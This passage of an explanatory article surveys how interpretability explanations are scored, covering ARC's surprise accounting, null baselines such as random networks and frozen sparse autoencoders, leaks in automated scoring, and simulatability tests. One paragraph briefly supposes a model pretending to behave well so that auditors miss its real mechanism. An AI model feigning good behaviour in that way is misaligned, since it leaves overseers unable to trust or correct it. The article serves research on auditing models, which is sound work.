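The 23 bits mean that someone picking the gates of such a circuit at random would get this exact structure about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) tries. ARC had built the bottom half by negating the top half, so it knew there was no further structure to find. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, whereas loss recovered gives no comparable point at which to stop looking for one.

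The third row of the table shows a weakness. Recognising the NOT pattern is essential to the full explanation but saves only 0.08 bits on its own. Starting with the AND and OR pattern would be worse, raising the total to 114.25 bits, because that pattern gives no information about the output without the NOT pattern. A search that adds one pattern at a time and keeps only real improvements could easily stop at the final OR gate, 84 bits short of the best answer. It would certainly stop there if it counted 254 inputs instead of 256, because adding the NOT pattern would then slightly increase the total. This matters because ARC hopes to find explanations of neural networks by gradient descent, the same method of gradual adjustment used to train them, and that method may depend on each step towards a good explanation lowering the total.

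### A low price for a narrow explanation

Penalizing an explanation for its length doesn't stop anyone from choosing convenient inputs. ARC's post covers only the case where all 256 inputs count, but its arithmetic extends to smaller tests. If only k of the inputs count, the OR-gate explanation has a total surprise of 1 + 0.415k bits, while the total for the complete explanation stays at 23 bits.

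| Inputs to explain | No explanation | Final OR gate | All gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9.3 | 23 |
| 53 | 53 | 22.997 | 23 |
| 54 | 54 | 23.4 | 23 |
| 256 | 256 | 107.25 | 23 |

For any k from 2 to 53, the metric ranks the OR-gate explanation first. This explanation isn't false, and it doesn't overclaim, since it gives each untested input only a 75% chance of TRUE. But it leaves out why the circuit never fails.

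The metric doesn't discourage deleting inconvenient data either. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, an explanation that assigns every prompt a 95% chance of compliance leaves about 286 bits of surprise. If someone deletes the 50 prompts where the model didn't comply, the explanation "it always complies" leaves none.

More data helps with common behaviour, because the length of a full explanation stays the same while the number of bits it saves grows with every input. Rare behaviour is harder to handle. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 of a million test inputs. An explanation that treats the misbehaviour as random, with odds of 1 in 100,000, needs about 180 bits to record which inputs were affected. If describing the mechanism behind the misbehaviour takes 200 bits, the explanation that leaves it out scores better, even though the mechanism might be the most important part for a safety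 auditor. A metric that measured only coverage would have slightly rewarded including it.

One proposal is to fit the explanation twice. Researchers would first find the explanation with the lowest total surprise for the model's overall performance, which should encourage a rich account of how the model works. They would then refit it with an objective focused on the rare event they care about, much as developers train a general model and then fine-tune it for a task. Because the second step starts from a good account of the model, it might need to add only a little.

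The circuit gives some reason for optimism. If researchers had shown only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and they could deduce from it that the circuit outputs TRUE on all of them. But the proposal works only for events that someone has thought to name, so it does not fully answer Kovarik's objection about behaviour that never appears in the test.

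### Slogans and lookup tables

Surprise accounting looks a lot like minimum description length (MDL), an established principle for choosing between statistical models. MDL favours the model that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and the data once the model is known. For the 256 outputs of ARC's circuit, MDL would pick the rule "always TRUE", which is very short and predicts every output correctly.

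That rule is a trivial explanation of the circuit because it would apply equally well to a circuit with completely different gates. MDL selects a simple replacement for the circuit, whereas surprise accounting requires an explanation of why this particular circuit behaves as it does. The rule does not reduce the total surprise, because no known feature of the gates makes it likely. The only way to establish the rule is to check all 256 outputs, and each TRUE adds 1 bit of surprise.

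Penalizing length deters people from submitting the whole model as its own explanation, but by itself it encourages short, uninformative explanations. To exclude both, the metric must also require the explanation to be based on the model's internals, as causal scrubbing does. ARC tries to enforce this by counting every unexplained coincidence, including those the explanation relies on.

A lookup table, such as a list of a thousand facts that a network has memorised, is harder to judge. ARC accepts the table as an explanation if no alternative has a lower total surprise. If the network uses some general rule, an explanation based on that rule may have a lower total surprise. Accepting the table seems right for a language model that writes "Obama" after "Barack", because there may be no deeper explanation than that the two words often appeared together in its training data.

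Treating "the model behaves well when asked to" as just another entry in the table would be dangerous, because the model might be pretending. If it is, an explanation that includes the pretence should have a lower total surprise, provided that the behaviour comes up often enough. But the table has the best score until somebody finds that explanation.

Searching for shorter explanations can also produce ones that score well on compression but misdescribe what goes on inside the model. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity could be shorter than one that lists them, but it would describe physics that the model doesn't know.

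### How the encoding changes the price

The number of bits depends on what the encoding takes as given. In ARC's example, noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit because AND and OR are the only options and are equally likely. Specifying which of the 15 gates it is would take another 3.9 bits. If the designer could have used any of the 16 possible two-input gates, naming one would take 4 bits instead of 1. The complete explanation leads by enough that small changes like these would not matter, but the 0.08-bit difference between the two middle explanations depends entirely on the encoding.

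The choice of encoding can be gamed. If an encoding has a single symbol for "the whole model", submitting the whole model again incurs almost no length penalty. A researcher could also pick an encoding after the fact that makes a favourite explanation look short. Fixing the encoding in advance would prevent this, but nobody has found a natural choice for neural networks. Researchers also disagree about what the surprise of an explanation is. It could be the number of bits needed to write it down, the amount it changes one's expectations about the model's internals, or the computation needed to use it. The first two give the same answer in ARC's circuit, but nobody has shown that they always do.

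### Trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applied surprise accounting to tiny trained networks. The smallest example has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and says which is the second largest, and it gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation involves three sets of checks:

- The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
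- The network treats the two numbers slightly differently in different regions of the input space. In four of those regions, checking which number has the larger weight costs 4 bits.
- In the two remaining regions, the weights are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. That is 11 bits of coincidence each, or 22 in total.

The sum is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC defines full understanding as a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Training probably had to make those weights nearly equal, so 40 bits of optimisation is plausible, and ARC is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands this network.

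The method in effect checks every region one by one, which sounds like the brute-force proof. The charge for length makes this acceptable here but not in a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the checks there would take far more bits than the weights contain.

A 32-parameter network was already harder, and ARC claims only to more or less understand it. ARC did not succeed with a 432-parameter network that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute; one, for example, tracks the largest number so far. They also used the same idea to build their own network, which scored 99%. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, or use what they had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. The explanation was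 therefore incomplete by ARC's standard, though the same findings would count as success in many interpretability papers.

ARC now pays less attention to surprise accounting. It mostly asks how accurately a method can estimate a model's average behaviour for a given amount of computation, and whether the method does at least as well as running the model on random inputs. This approach again measures length by computation, as the proofs did, but does not require certainty.

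The new measure can also be gamed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) pointed out that an explanation could simply state the right answer, which takes very little space and gives a perfect estimate. It proposes asking about the model's average behaviour in many randomly chosen contexts, and limiting the explanation to roughly the size of the model so that it has no room for a separate answer to every question. The limit still allows explanations as long and incomprehensible as the model. ARC accepts this because it wants an algorithm, not a person, to use the explanation.

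ARC also requires estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimate must follow from the model's structure, and the method may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the only information about a model is that its average output should be 0, and the model then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 outputs but still estimate 0 for all other inputs, unless the model's structure gave a reason to expect more. This guards against narrow explanations more directly than penalising length does, because good behaviour on the tested inputs is not treated as evidence about the rest.

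So far the method works best on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer in networks with random weights, without running any inputs through them. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods had roughly 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation.

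The new method did especially well on rare events, which surprise accounting tends to neglect. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. For a similar amount of computation, the new method had a relative error below 30% even for events 100 times rarer than that.

But Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights, and interpretability aims to explain what training adds. Earlier work on small trained transformers was less encouraging. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that research, methods that use the model's internals estimated the probabilities of rare events better than simple sampling did, but worse than the best methods that only observe inputs and outputs.

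A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organisation did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving structured networks, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag. Paul Christiano, who returned that year to lead ARC, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He considers the first very likely and the second less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

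## The case for testing metrics against empty explanations

A third group of researchers would keep the existing metrics but first test them on explanations known to be empty. In their view, a score is evidence for an explanation only if an empty one scores worse on the same test.

A high score is evidence that an explanation is good only if good explanations get such scores more often than empty ones do. Suppose nine in ten good explanations score at least 0.87 on some test. If nine in ten empty explanations do too, a score that high doesn't help researchers tell which kind they have. If only one in ten empty explanations does, the same score multiplies the odds that the explanation is good by nine. Researchers can't tell from the score alone which of these cases they are in.

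The slogan "it always complies" earns no credit when scored against a null baseline. A rule that ignores the prompt and always answers "complies" gets exactly the same score as the slogan, whether or not someone has deleted the 50 awkward prompts. This comparison doesn't require knowing how the model works or agreeing on how many bits an explanation takes.

It is hard to build an explanation that is really empty. When a baseline scores almost as well as a real explanation, the metric may be weak. But the data may also contain structure that any method would find, or the baseline may have learned something through the parts its designers did not fix.

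### Saliency maps and a dead salmon

In an early check of this kind, in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues gave a model random weights and found that saliency maps could still look plausible (recounted in Méloux et al., 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*). A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks just as convincing for that network is poor evidence of what the original model learned in training.

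The salmon comes from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. They found spots in its brain that seemed to predict those situations. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by luck.

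Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system that they know contains no relevant mechanism, and still get an explanation. A correction for multiple tests would have dealt with the original fish. It doesn't help when a result is far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network. They therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null hypothesis. The researcher scores the explanation of the trained network, applies the same method to B randomised networks, and calculates

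p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks, an explanation passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at most four of the networks match it. Even 20 networks can be enough, since p is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them matches it.

Researchers have tested probes by comparing a trained network with random copies of it. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. In BERT, an older language model from Google, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained network than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

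The other layers can still contain grammatical information. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and it survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the trained network with the random one measures what the trained layers have added, while a comparison with guessing also counts what was already in the embeddings.

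The choice of null therefore determines what the test measures. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. A probe for the latitude and longitude of place names explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone and about 38% from the output of the random layers. The trained network's last layers did clearly better than that. So the trained layers add some geographic information, but a researcher who compared the probe with guessing would have credited them with far more than they contribute.

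### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put SAEs through the same kind of check. They worked with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
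- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before its first step of training;
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random embedding for every token each time it appears, so that a word never looks the same twice.

Most of the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of text. The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. They measured how often the judge ranked an active example above an inactive one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

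On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively badly, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew. Explained variance showed broadly the same pattern. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts so badly that replacing its activations with a reconstruction hardly changes its loss.

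The control shows that the metric can detect when words have no consistent link to activations, since the descriptions were then useless to the judge. Other variations gave mixed results. On Pythia-1B, an SAE trained on only 1 million tokens got much worse interpretability scores in the later layers. But a tiny SAE with only four features active at a time scored about as well as the standard one, although it reconstructed the activations far less accurately.

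The features differed even where the average scores matched. In the untrained network, one feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". A feature from the eighth layer of the trained model was active on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and rises as it spreads over more. It increased with depth in the trained model and stayed lower in the random ones. When a feature in a random network responded to many tokens, its description usually scored badly. Some features in the trained model responded to many tokens and still got good descriptions, but this wasn't visible in the average score.

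Random networks can contain such features because language itself has a sparse structure: any passage involves only a few of the many things a text can be about. Suppose each activation is a sum of a few active features plus noise, x = Dz + ε, where z says which features are active and D holds their directions. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The same features are still active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can find them again. In small experiments on artificial data and word embeddings, passing the data through a random MLP even seemed to make it easier to reconstruct from few features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure from the text or create some of it.

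This result is therefore better explained by structure in the data than by a broken metric. "The word *papers*" is a good description of a feature that responds to "papers", and it deserves its high score. But a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found what the model learned. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) list this as an open problem for the whole field: researchers cannot yet reliably tell which patterns in a network come from its input, which belong to its processing, and which exist mainly in the minds of the people studying it.

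Other SAE researchers have found differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues accept both results. The first fits their own finding that the gap is larger in small models. For the second, they suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not appear in the data as rare, separate items the way unusual words do in text. A random network would then have less structure in its input to pass on, which would make the baseline easier to beat. They also say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that the average scores don't show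 it.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE trained on a random network can still learn whatever structure is present in the network's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained network and made part of the SAE random.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. They counted a true feature as found if some direction in the SAE nearly matched it, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

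When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK allows exactly 20 active features on every input, while BatchTopK only requires an average of 20 over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, so the other SAEs had learned a different dictionary that reconstructed the data fairly well.

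In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in the number of features recovered.

This is partly because, with the frequencies used in the test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore explain a lot of variance by learning those features and approximating the rest roughly. Even so, explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the rare features.

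Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. Each restricts either the SAE's encoder, which determines when features are active, or its decoder, which holds their directions.

- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns to make the best of them.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
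- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what triggers each feature are random and fixed. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of text. The interpretability score was GPT-4o mini's accuracy in sorting 50 active and 50 inactive passages using a description of the feature. The probing test used the one feature that best indicated some property, such as whether a review was positive, to classify new texts. The editing test took a statement such as "Paris is in France" and swapped in feature values from "Tokyo". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French, and the score averages success on both.

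In the main comparison, the best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The detailed BatchTopK results are less uniform.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
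| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Only the soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing, while the frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing. In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs beat the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

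A baseline can be empty for one metric but not for another. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a good score from that baseline doesn't show that these metrics reward empty explanations. The frozen encoder is the proper null for both, and it did noticeably worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. On probing, it kept about 62% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. These results are still surprisingly good for random triggers, which again suggests that the activations contain a lot of structure that almost any method can pick up.

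For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers sampled random directions to match the overall spread of real activations. With completely random directions, the probing score fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

The soft-frozen decoder is less constrained than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, and conclude that this SAE can't have learned the true features. Their calculation rules out a close match but not a partial one. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so every feature could be about 30 times more similar to a meaningful direction than a random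 direction typically would be.

Their best evidence against this objection comes from tightening the limit. When each direction had to keep a similarity of 0.95, its maximum similarity to a perpendicular target fell to 0.31. Explained variance dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing only fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. If those scores depended mainly on how closely features match something real, they should have fallen further. The researchers also noticed that ordinary SAEs behave somewhat like this baseline early in training. After 5% of its training, one SAE had nearly reached its final explained variance, while most of its directions had barely moved.

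The editing results need their own null, an edit that changes nothing. It would score about 0.5, because it would leave the language alone but fail completely to move Paris. One baseline on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and probed no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. On that model, and on a later layer of Gemma, trained SAEs hardly beat doing nothing, so the close scores there are little evidence of whether the baselines are any good.

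SAE researchers could also object that features are meant to work in groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and manipulate features individually, and that the best baselines were only 3% to 8% behind even when each probe could use five features. They stress that they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train all three baselines and interpret the gap on each metric separately. This advice is sounder than the headline comparison, because the gap means something different for each pair of baseline and metric.

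### Scoring without reading the explanation

Random networks and frozen SAEs are both used to test whether a good score means that researchers have found something the model learned. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the more basic question of whether a judge needs the explanation at all. Several widely used tests have items put together in a way that lets a simple rule answer them without the explanation.

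Fuzzing is the clearest case. Chen studied runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, where a typical run has 20 active passages and five inactive ones. In an active passage, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation. An inactive passage has no activations, so the software marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up, including active tokens below the 30% threshold.

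Suppose a feature is active on four tokens in every active passage, with strengths of 10, 4, 2 and 1. Only the 10 and the 4 reach the threshold, so each active passage has two marks, while each inactive passage gets four. Anyone who notices this can sort the passages by counting marks, without reading the text. In the real runs on GPT-2 small, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

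Chen scored a rule that only counts the marks in a passage. It answers "inactive" if the passage has the number of marks that the software gives to inactive passages, and "active" otherwise. Across 500 features and 1,001 runs, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969. The original language-model judges, which saw the descriptions, scored 0.838.

The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because Chen supplied the number of marks on the inactive passages in advance, and a judge doesn't get that number. A second rule used only the marks visible in a run. It labels a passage "active" whenever it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage, and it scored 0.905. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs from a Gemma model, its lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

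Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by rerunning the scoring software. The rerun reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

Other tests have similar leaks. Most of Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 are centred on the token where the feature is most active. In simulation scoring, a rule that predicts activity only on the middle token gets a correlation of 0.73. Chen trained a small model on such passages without descriptions, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with descriptions. In the data OpenAI released with its original method, the five passages that most activate each neuron come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, although GPT-4 did not see the order.

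Chen proposes a condition in two parts for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. Let S(e) be the judge's score with the real explanation e, S(ẽ) the score with an explanation borrowed from another feature, and R the best score of any rule that ignores the explanation. The condition is

S(e) > R and S(ẽ) ≤ R

The first part excludes scores that could result from how the test was built, and the second excludes a judge that does well whatever description it gets. The language models on Neuronpedia fail the first part because 0.838 is less than 0.969.

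To see whether anything could pass, Chen built new 64-token passages in which the most active token could fall anywhere. The best rule based on position had a correlation of 0.015 on these passages. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Across 49 features, it scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it met both parts of the condition. The open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. Most of Jev's score came from picking out the right tokens within a passage, which is harder than telling active passages from random ones.

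These figures show that the judge used the explanations, but not that the explanations are good. A correlation of 0.331 means the predictions account for about 11% of the variance in the features' activity.

Failing the condition doesn't prove that a judge exploited the leak, either. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main judges in the stored runs, had scored 0.861 when Chen ran it on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001 on the rebuilt ones, so it had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main judge, accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no mark, so it may have been using a different clue. The leak therefore makes a stored score poor evidence, but the score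 isn't necessarily wrong, and Chen did not find that published rankings of features or SAEs were in the wrong order.

### What a null baseline leaves out

Each of these baselines removes one thing and leaves others in place, so beating one doesn't mean beating the rest.

| Baseline | What is random or missing | What is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Random network (Heap and colleagues) | Everything the network learned | Structure in the text, a fully trained SAE |
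| Frozen decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | The features' directions | A trained network and encoder |
| Frozen encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | What triggers each feature | A trained network, decoder and thresholds |
| Counting marks (Chen) | The description and the text | Clues from how the test was built |
| Shuffled descriptions (Chen) | The match between description and feature | The judge and the passages |

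An accurate description of the feature that responds to "papers" in an untrained network should easily beat a shuffled one and could satisfy Chen's condition, but it would reveal nothing that the network had learned. Conversely, an SAE might beat every frozen baseline even though its judge never needed to read the descriptions. A researcher who claims that a described feature reflects what the model learned therefore needs at least two baselines, a random network and a shuffled description.

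Null baselines also give no reason to reject a copy of the whole model, which easily beats any random network or simple rule. They can't be used to choose between rival explanations that both beat the baseline. In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, a network copies an input X, which is either 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B. It outputs 1 if either part is 1, so its output always equals X. To test a circuit, researchers set everything outside it to 0.

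| Circuit | Matches the output when X = 0 | Matches the output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No |
| A alone | Yes | Yes |
| B alone | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes |

Three circuits beat the empty one: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. All three have perfect faithfulness, but only the last describes the whole network. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates that correct answer and leaves a tie between the other two. Researchers can tell the circuits apart by intervening on the network. If they set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same change to B rules out the circuit with only A.

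For this reason, Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a low bar. They want researchers to report every explanation that fits the evidence equally well and to look for interventions that would narrow the list. The interventions to try are obvious in the example, but finding them in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, is an unsolved problem.

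## The case for judging explanations by what they let people predict or do

A fourth group of researchers would judge all explanations by whether their predictions come true, just as researchers use interventions to judge rival circuits. The true cause of a behaviour is usually unknown, but researchers can check whether people who have an explanation predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs better than people who don't, or whether it helps them with a practical task such as fixing a fault. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can rely on them to evaluate a model.

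Judging explanations by what they let people predict or do makes it possible to compare circuits, features and sentences on the same scale. It also provides a baseline, which is how well the same reader does without the explanation. The slogan "it always complies" implies that no change to a prompt will stop the model complying. If half the changes in a test do stop it, a reader who relies on the slogan will be right only half the time, no better than a coin flip.

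### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it lets a reader predict what the model will do on altered versions of the input. Suppose a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even if it was right about eagles.

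Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into two scores. Precision is the share of altered questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer. It covers only questions for which the explanation supports a prediction: "omnivores can eat meat" gives no hint of how the model will answer "Can pigs use chopsticks?" Generality measures how varied those questions are:

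generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the questions

Without the second score, an explanation could earn perfect precision by applying to almost nothing.

In one study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their own answers to yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Language models wrote ten altered questions for each explanation, and crowd workers used the explanation to predict the model's answers to them. Precision, the share of predictions that matched the model's answers, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one mismatch, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then said it would not be hard to find pork belly there.

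To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced the models to justify answers they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. The ratings barely correlated with precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (about 0.38). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more predictive.

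The 80% figure is hard to interpret, though, because the study did not measure how well people predict the answers without the explanation. The models got about 76% of the original questions right, so a well-informed reader who ignored the explanations and assumed the models would be correct might have done nearly as well.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Earlier studies used a simpler test, in which the reader sees a question and the model's explanation, then predicts the model's answer to that question. An explanation can pass this test just by stating the answer. For example, "I chose B because B is correct" lets the reader predict the answer perfectly but doesn't explain why the model chose B.

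Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. Their reader, or simulator, is usually another language model. It predicts each answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation leaks the answer. The score is

LAS = ½ (D_leak + D_other)

D_leak is the change in the simulator's accuracy when it gets the explanation as well as the question, measured only on explanations that leak. D_other is the same change for explanations that don't leak. The two groups get equal weight regardless of size.

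Suppose there are 100 questions and 80 of the explanations leak.

| Explanations | Questions | Right from question alone | Right with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak the answer | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Don't leak it | 20 | 12 | 8 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 88 | +16 points |

These explanations score 88% on the simple test, but their LAS is ½ (25 − 20), or 2.5 points, because the ones that don't give the answer away tend to mislead.

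The correction changed the rankings. On a set of commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 92% of its answers, slightly more than the 90% for explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator predicted 94% of a model's answers, but the LAS was −15.8.

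Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking, where an explanation gives away the answer, as a fault in itself. A good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious, and they estimate that 85% of the human explanations of commonsense questions leaked too. But leaking does distort human ratings. The best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation leaked.

LAS reduces the reward for restating the answer but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model states its answer in 99 of 100 explanations and writes something irrelevant in the last. If the simulator would have got 70% of the 99 right from the questions alone, D_leak is 30 points. D_other is 0 as long as the irrelevant remark doesn't change the simulator's answer, so the LAS is 15 points for explanations with no content. It is also unclear whether a language model is a fair stand-in for a human reader. When three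 of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 items, their scores for individual explanations correlated with the automatic ones at only 0.29.

Asking readers to predict the model's answer to an altered question is better protection against explanations that merely reveal its original answer. If enough of the alterations change the model's answer, knowing that it originally chose B helps readers little.

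### CHIVE

Most tests with altered inputs have used hints that researchers placed in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. The researchers therefore know the likely cause of the model's answer in advance, and it is always the same kind of cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) wanted to study behaviours that nobody had planted. Their automated system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

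1. *Sample.* The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. The main test used 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
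3. *Investigate.* An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In every experiment it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high ratings.

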